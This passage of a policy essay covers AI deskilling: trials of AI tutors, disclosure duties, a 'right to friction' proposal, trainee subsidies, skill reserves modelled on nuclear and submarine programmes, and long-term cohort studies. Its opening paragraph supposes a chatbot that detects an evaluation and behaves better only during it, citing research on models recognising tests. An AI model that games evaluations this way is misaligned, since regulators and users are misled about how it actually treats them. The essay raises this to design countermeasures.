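A company that has to pass a test has an incentive to do so as cheaply as possible. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A chatbot could similarly tutor users patiently when it detected a trial and give everyone else instant answers. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which AI models recognised that they were being evaluated, so a chatbot could behave this way even if nobody at the company intended it.

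The regulator can make this harder by buying ordinary accounts without telling the company and choosing the subject at random from a long list. It should keep the final questions secret, since a product that drilled users on known questions would raise scores without teaching the subject. After the product goes on sale, the regulator could check whether it still treats users as it treated people in the trial.

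Frequent updates are harder to deal with, because a developer may replace the model several times a year and the version that passed could be gone before the results are published. Repeating a full trial after each update would be too slow. A regulator could instead require a new trial when the company changes how the product gives help, and check smaller updates by sending the product the same few hundred requests each time. A change from giving hints to giving complete answers would justify another trial.

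### Disclosure, learning modes and a "right to friction"

Requiring companies that market AI for education to publish results would avoid most of the difficulty of setting a pass mark. They would have to report how well their users performed without the AI, the size of the trial, and the uncertainty in the result. Many individual users would ignore the results, but a school system could use them to choose between two AI tutors. Without a common test, each company would choose the measure that made its product look best, probably improvement during AI-assisted practice.

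Another light duty on developers would be to offer an optional learning mode. Several large developers already have one, so the duty would cost them very little but also change little. The people who most need the mode may be the least likely to choose it. The duty would be more useful if employers and schools could make the mode the default for their users.

*The Right to Friction* (Valente, 2026) is more ambitious. By friction, Valente means resistance such as counterarguments and challenges. His seven proposals include telling users that they can ask for friction, requiring that some systems be shown, before sale, to be capable of providing it, and having companies report how their products affect users' ability to deliberate. He would also classify companion chatbots as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. He published the paper on a European Commission platform for public contributions,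 so it is not Commission policy, and he says he drafted it with help from AI.

The main measure Valente proposes is a "deliberation deficit":

Δ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ max(0, F_th − F(s)) · A(s) ds

F_th is the least friction a person needs to think independently, F(s) is the friction the AI provides at moment s, and A(s) is the person's autonomy at that moment. The deficit grows whenever the AI provides less friction than F_th.

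If two people each use an AI for ten hours with a shortfall of 0.5, the one with an autonomy of 0.8 accumulates a deficit of 4 and the one with an autonomy of 0.2 accumulates a deficit of 1. Yet Valente claims that the least autonomous people accumulate the deficit fastest, which could be true only if they needed much more friction or received much less of it. The proposal also includes no tested way to measure friction or autonomy, so a regulator could not use the formula to check whether a company was complying.

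The simpler parts of the proposal are more workable. A company could easily tell new users how to make the AI question them. A good chatbot will already question users who ask it to, and the experiment with DeepSeek suggests that a paragraph of instructions may be enough. A right to ask for friction would therefore cost companies little, but it would give most users nothing they don't already have.

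### Who would lose from a mandate?

A law that made AI ask questions before answering would most clearly burden adults who simply want an answer. Somebody translating a menu doesn't want to learn the language, and the questions would waste their time without protecting anyone else. Even with students, AI cannot always tell whether a question is for homework or out of curiosity. A default that adults can change respects their choice better than a fixed restriction, but it protects fewer people. Schools and employers should be able to fix the setting for pupils and for professionals in critical work, because they are responsible for what those people can do.

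Friction can also exclude people with disabilities. A tutor that requires a typed attempt before it helps is a barrier for someone who has difficulty typing, and a 20-minute limit gives a slow reader less help than a fast one. Designers can accept spoken attempts and set limits by the number of problems instead of minutes. Users should be able to turn off a restriction that gets in their way without proving a disability to a software company. Some pupils would abuse this, but a teacher who knows them is better placed to notice than the developer.

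Any tool used in urgent work also needs an immediate override. A nurse checking a dose during an emergency should get the answer right away and can do the practice question later.

A compulsory test would burden small companies most. Paying 800 people $25 an hour for a 20-hour trial would cost $400,000, which is less than 1% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 million a year but 40% for one that sells $1 million. The rule might then protect large developers from smaller ones with better designs. A regulator could exempt products with few users, or run the trials itself and charge companies in proportion to their sales.

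Competition also provides the best argument for a mandate. If only one developer makes its chatbot withhold answers, its users may leave, even if the design is good for them. A mandate would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered. Users could still turn to foreign services or run a downloaded model on their own computers, where no regulator could enforce the rule.

A government could begin with products sold to schools, where teachers can supervise their use and unaided exams are already normal. If independent trials in schools repeatedly found that one design left pupils better able to work alone, the government could require that design in educational products and start testing it elsewhere. The evidence is too mixed to justify a wider rule. Written guidance raised scores in one experiment but not in another, and ordinary chatbots did harm in Turkey but seem to have helped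 students in the United States.

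## What training, reserve skills and measurement could public money pay for?

Besides funding better-designed software, a government could subsidize junior jobs, pay a small reserve of people to keep practicing a skill, and fund long-term tests of what people can do without AI. The tests look like the best value, because they are cheap and would show whether a country needs the jobs or the reserve. Job subsidies are the riskiest, because employers can claim them for people they would have hired anyway.

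### Paying employers to take on trainees

Training can depend heavily on routine work that AI may take over. In Switzerland, for example, surveys of firms have found that the average apprentice's work is worth more than the firm spends on the apprentice. If AI did the same work for almost nothing, many of these firms would lose money on apprentices, and a subsidy could cover the loss.

Suppose a government pays $10,000 for each junior post, and a firm that would have hired nine trainees hires twelve. The government pays $120,000 for all twelve posts, but only three are additional, so each additional trainee costs $40,000. If 60% of trainees finish, roughly the recent rate for English apprentices, each additional qualified person costs about $67,000.

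The firm still has the $90,000 paid for the other nine posts, so that money is not a pure loss to society. But the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage this way, the unnecessary $90,000 costs society $27,000, or $9,000 per additional trainee.

It is not pessimistic to assume that one post in four is additional. From 2002 the government piloted free training for low-skilled employees in England and paid employers for the lost working time. Laura Abramovsky and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in training in the pilot areas. The government extended the scheme nationally as Train to Gain, and in 2009 the National Audit Office reported that half of the employers would have arranged similar training without the subsidy.

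Employers can also change who gets training, or when, to collect a subsidy. The Netherlands once gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found that workers just over 40 received more training than those just under 40, largely because employers had postponed training until workers turned 40.

A training levy taxes employers and lets them recover the money by training people. Since 2017 large British employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million. In the levy's first full year, English apprenticeship starts fell to about 376,000, from about 495,000 the year before. New training rules and charges for smaller firms took effect at the same time, so the levy may not have caused all of the fall. Employers also spent levy money on management courses for experienced staff. In January 2026 the government stopped funding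 most new master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21. A levy meant to protect entry-level work would need a similar restriction from the start.

A common way to avoid paying for existing trainee posts is to subsidise only those above the number a firm had in the past. This works badly when AI is reducing that number, because a firm that keeps trainees it would otherwise have cut gets nothing. The table compares three versions of a $10,000 grant for two firms that each have nine trainees. The first firm would keep all nine without a grant. The second would cut to five, because it loses $7,000 on each of the other four.

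| Posts that earn the grant | Firm that would keep nine | Firm that would cut to five |
|---|---|---|
| All | $90,000, no posts saved | $90,000, four posts saved |
| Only those above nine | Nothing | Nothing, four posts lost |
| Only those above six | $30,000, no posts saved | $30,000, four posts saved |

If the two kinds of firm are equally common, subsidising every post costs $45,000 per post saved, while subsidising only those above six costs $15,000. But the lower threshold fails if the losses are larger. At $9,000 per trainee, the second firm would lose $36,000 to collect a $30,000 subsidy, so it would cut the posts.

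The government might do better to focus on firms that are about to stop training altogether. Samuel Mühlemann and colleagues found that costs affected whether Swiss firms trained apprentices, but had little effect on how many they took on once they decided to train.

The grant should also depend on what the trainee learns, since a firm could otherwise fill a subsidised post and let AI do the work. A government could pay $4,000 when the trainee starts and $6,000 when the trainee passes a test without AI. Firms would then prefer candidates who were likely to pass anyway, but a test at the start would let the government pay for improvement instead.

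Some of the larger spending proposals tied to AI would mainly help people whom AI has already displaced, rather than prevent lock-in. Jordan suggests a $7 billion fund for lifelong learning, $5–10 billion for communities that lose jobs, and a retraining programme modelled on the GI Bill, which paid for American veterans' education. The $7 billion would come from the existing Department of Education budget, so its real cost depends on what the department would stop doing.

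Brookings does not estimate what a subsidy for junior posts would cost. It considers teacher training the most valuable investment in education policy now, and says governments have not committed most of the money for it. American public schools have about 3.2 million teachers, so a $1,500 course for each of them would cost about $4.8 billion, which is a lot to spend before anyone has tested whether the course changes how much pupils learn.

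### How the United States keeps nuclear design skills in use

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, and for decades its weapons designers mostly maintained existing warheads. In 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to give them practice in the other skills their work requires. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* makes it national policy to "continually exercise" all the capabilities needed to design, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. The programme must pass skills and direct experience to the next generation of designers, and demonstrate their abilities through work such as prototypes and flight tests. The programme's earlier text, *50 U.S.C. § 2538b*, required such demonstrations only "periodically".

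The budget figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. American budget years begin in the previous October.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile Responsiveness | $69 million | $70 million | $153 million or $175 million |
| All nuclear weapons activities | $19.3 billion | $20.4 billion | $27.4 billion |

A separate law provided another $80 million for the programme. The amount requested for 2027 is uncertain because two tables in the request appear to swap the programme's figure with that of a neighbouring programme. In 2026, the regular budget for keeping these skills in use was only about a third of 1% of regular spending on nuclear weapons.

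These documents give little basis for judging whether the programme works. The law does not require a test of individual designers. The NNSA, which runs the programme, also plans to work on seven warhead modernisations at once in 2027, and designers with that much ordinary work might keep their skills without a special programme.

The programme's purpose may also be changing. The 2027 request moves it into a new group called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the group's mission includes delivering new nuclear capabilities faster, and that its requested budget is $499 million, up from $305 million for its component parts. Making prototypes can both preserve skill and speed up new weapons. But if the two purposes conflict, managers with a deadline have a reason to give the work to whoever is already fastest, and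 trainees would learn less.

Funding for future specialists is also insecure. The Department of Energy requested nothing for its Academic Programs budget in 2027, down from $100 million in 2026, although it asked for 35% more for weapons activities overall. It planned to restore $26 million in 2028. The 2027 request still includes $9.5 million for a graduate fellowship programme that helps recruit and train future staff.

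The same law requires the NNSA to estimate regularly how long it would need to conduct an underground nuclear test if the president ordered one. The NNSA must also list the skills and equipment required and assess their condition. A similar requirement would be useful for AI. For example, a health authority could report how many days its hospitals would need to resume a given number of examinations without AI.

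However, a government that copied this programme to prevent AI lock-in would have to add a requirement that engineers practise without AI. The statute doesn't require this, and engineers can "exercise" a design capability while AI does much of the design. Congress has also given the NNSA $115 million to use AI to speed up its nuclear security work.

### Keeping submarine designers together in Britain

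Before Britain designed its Astute attack submarines, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had gone years with little design work, and many experienced designers had left. The first Astute was years late, and the programme went more than £1 billion over budget. The loss of designers was one cause, along with an overambitious contract and trouble with new design software.

The Ministry of Defence asked RAND, an American research organisation, how to avoid repeating this after Astute. RAND's report, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), estimated that Britain needed a core of about 200 people working continuously on submarine design. Some specialties needed only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each. Without a new design programme, the workforce could soon fall below this level.

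Schank and colleagues advised the ministry to invest in the core every year, settle construction schedules early and work with other countries. They considered several ways to keep the designers busy between programmes, including improving Astute in stages, producing early designs for possible submarines, and designing unmanned craft or diesel submarines for export. The US Navy faced a similar gap, and RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* recommended starting the next design early and spreading it over more years. If that seemed too risky, the report advised the Navy to pay for more designers than its current work required.

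Suppose each of the 200 British designers cost £100,000 a year. Keeping them through a ten-year gap would cost £200 million, so the reserve would pay for itself if it prevented a fifth of a £1 billion overrun. This estimate leaves out the value of anything they designed in the meantime.

Britain never properly tested keeping designers in reserve without a submarine to build, because it soon decided to replace its Vanguard missile submarines. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise Command Paper* (2024) reports £4 billion in later contracts to develop SSN-AUKUS, an attack submarine that Barrow is due to build in the 2030s. The ministry is now expanding the nuclear workforce to meet demand. Regular orders seem to have kept the design teams in work, but a government cannot order submarines just to give designers practice.

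### Would a reserve work for civilian skills?

A reserve is easier to organise for warheads and submarines than for most civilian work. The government is the only domestic customer, the specialists work at a few sites, and officials can count how many people each specialty needs. Officials would find it harder to identify the 200 people who would preserve a country's ability to write software or audit companies, because thousands of employers use these skills in different ways. Many people will also probably keep practising these skills without being paid to.

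The time available also differs. Submarine designers can rebuild a team over several years, at great expense, before the navy needs the next boat, while a reserve of doctors would have to be ready within days. A hospital may be able to recruit from abroad, though.

As a larger civilian comparison, Jordan cites the $52.7 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act committed to American semiconductors. He treats it as proof that preserving an industry is far cheaper than rebuilding it. This is weak evidence for a skills reserve, because much of the money helps companies build factories, and lost know-how is only one reason chip manufacturing had moved abroad.

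For a skill such as finding polyps, a regional reserve could still be affordable. Suppose 20 doctors from five hospitals each practise without AI one day a week, for 44 weeks a year. That adds up to 880 days, or four full-time doctors. If a full-time doctor costs $400,000 a year, the reserve costs $1.6 million a year. It would provide four doctors per hospital, the minimum in the earlier staffing example, with no cover for illness.

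The region would have to consider the doctors' ages as well as their skill, because 20 doctors aged 60 would all retire soon. The contract could require them to teach trainees and pass an annual test. It should also specify what happens in an outage, since a hospital might refuse to release its doctors when another hospital needed them.

Some old methods aren't worth keeping, even in critical work. The NNSA stopped using certain production processes for safety reasons and has not used others for over 30 years. The Department of Energy plans to replace them with safer, more efficient ones. A reserve should preserve the ability to do the job, which may not require keeping the old method.

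### Testing the same people for years

A cohort study follows the same people over time. For colonoscopy, it should include both experienced doctors and trainees.

| What to measure | How | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | New recorded cases, with pay for correct answers | Yearly, or every six months for trainees |
| Catching the AI's mistakes | Cases with errors planted in the software's output | Yearly |
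| AI use and unaided practice | The software's logs and hospital records | Continuously |
| Recovery | A retest after two weeks, with practice for a randomly chosen half | When a doctor's score falls |

The retest would help distinguish a temporary loss from lock-in. Comparing those who practised with those who didn't would separate the effect of practice from regression to the mean.

By the formula in the previous section, the study would need about 400 people in each group at the end to detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. If 10% left each year for five years, it would have to start with about 680 in each. Testing both groups at the start and then every year would take about 6,400 tests. At $1,000 per test, including the doctors' time, the tests would cost $6.4 million over five years, or about a tenth of what the Stockpile Responsiveness Program received for 2026 alone. Research staff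 and analysis would cost extra.

They would probably also need more doctors than this, because doctors at one hospital share equipment, patients and habits. A large country could recruit enough doctors through a national study, while smaller countries could use the same test and combine their results.

### Creating a comparison group

If every hospital adopts the software at once, a fall in scores could be due to AI or to anything else that changed that year. A staggered roll-out avoids this problem by introducing the software at different times in randomly chosen places. Mexico did this in the late 1990s with Progresa, a programme that paid poor families to send their children to school and clinics. It began in 320 of 506 study villages and reached the rest later, so researchers could compare the two groups in the meantime.

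Suppose a health service introduces diagnostic software in 40 hospitals, with ten starting each year. When the first ten have used it for three years, the last ten have not yet started. Once they do, researchers can only compare hospitals that have used it for longer with those that have used it for less time. If doctors lose most of their skill in the first two years, a later comparison will miss it, so tests of doctors' skill have to begin before the first hospital gets the software.

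Patients at the last hospitals to get the software have to wait for any benefit. The delay is easier to justify if the supplier could not equip every hospital at once, and harder if the software is already known to save many lives.

Repeated skill surveys cover more people but give less information about causes. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving with an interviewer present. Its second round tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, before most people had used a chatbot for long, so it is a good baseline for general skills. But the first two rounds were about ten years apart in most countries, which is too long a gap for a government deciding on a rule now. A smaller test every two years would help, although even a clear national decline would not show that AI caused it.

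Researchers could also study dependence during outages, which remove AI from people who didn't choose to stop using it. They could compare recent and long-term users who had performed equally well before they adopted AI. A larger drop in output among the long-term users would suggest that dependence had grown. But a one-day outage also disrupts schedules and confuses people, so a drop in output would not by itself show lost skill.

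Such a study needs preparation, because most outages end before anybody could design one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers. Researchers who were already monitoring hospital networks detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Their work shows the value of collecting data beforehand, although this was not an AI outage and they measured computer services rather than doctors' work. Public money could pay for agreements under which hospitals would release anonymous records of delays and errors after an AI failure.

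### What results should start or end a rule?

A government should decide how it will respond before it sees the results. Otherwise, supporters of a practice rule can treat any decline as alarming, and opponents can always ask for another study. Jordan recommends setting triggers for adjustment in advance, with public reporting and independent oversight. The table lists possible triggers for colonoscopy, based on the share of polyps that doctors find without AI when they review recordings.

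| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-term users score at least 5 points lower, and the uncertainty range excludes a loss below 2 points | Require practice at randomly chosen hospitals |
| The loss disappears after two weeks' practice | Keep a refresher course ready, with no permanent rule |
| Trainees who learned with AI score at least 5 points lower | Require an unaided test before they qualify, and change their training |
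| Required practice does not improve scores | End or redesign the rule |
| Two successive rounds rule out a loss of 5 points at hospitals exempt from the rule | End the rule and keep testing a small sample |

Without the exempt hospitals, no one could tell whether doctors scored well because of the practice rule or would have done so anyway.

The study also has to be large enough to show reliably whether a trigger has been reached. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a comparison of 400 doctors with 400 others has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. With 13 in each group, the margin is nearly 8 points, and the study could not reliably distinguish a serious loss from none. The 5-point trigger is only an example. Doctors would have to estimate how many more cancers they would miss after a loss of that size, and a less dangerous task could have a looser trigger.

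### What do governments fund now?

Public money already supports related research. In February 2025 the British government announced £11 million for a breast screening trial with nearly 700,000 women, to test whether one radiologist using AI can do work that now takes two. The following month, Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million fund for research on AI safeguards, control, alignment and society's resilience, with grants of up to £200,000. The five-year colonoscopy study would cost more than twenty times the fund's maximum grant.

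Neither programme was set up to measure deskilling over many years. Such a study could exist elsewhere, funded from a general budget for medicine or education, but a government should not assume that somebody is already collecting the data. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents of seven leading AI developers from 2022 to 2025 and found little discussion of deskilling, so the companies may not be collecting this data either.

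Governments could start most quickly by adding a test of skill without AI to research they already fund. The breast-screening trial could test its radiologists without AI every year for a small fraction of its budget, and keep testing them after the main results appear. Brookings proposes that American science agencies experiment with grants for unusually original work, which might encourage researchers to think for themselves but would not measure their ability to do so.

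A long study also needs protection from changes of government. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $900 million in contracts at the US Education Department's research arm, including work on studies that followed students for years. If a cohort loses its funding after two years, nobody can later test what its members could do in the third year. A government could reduce this risk by giving an independent body the money for all five years at the start.
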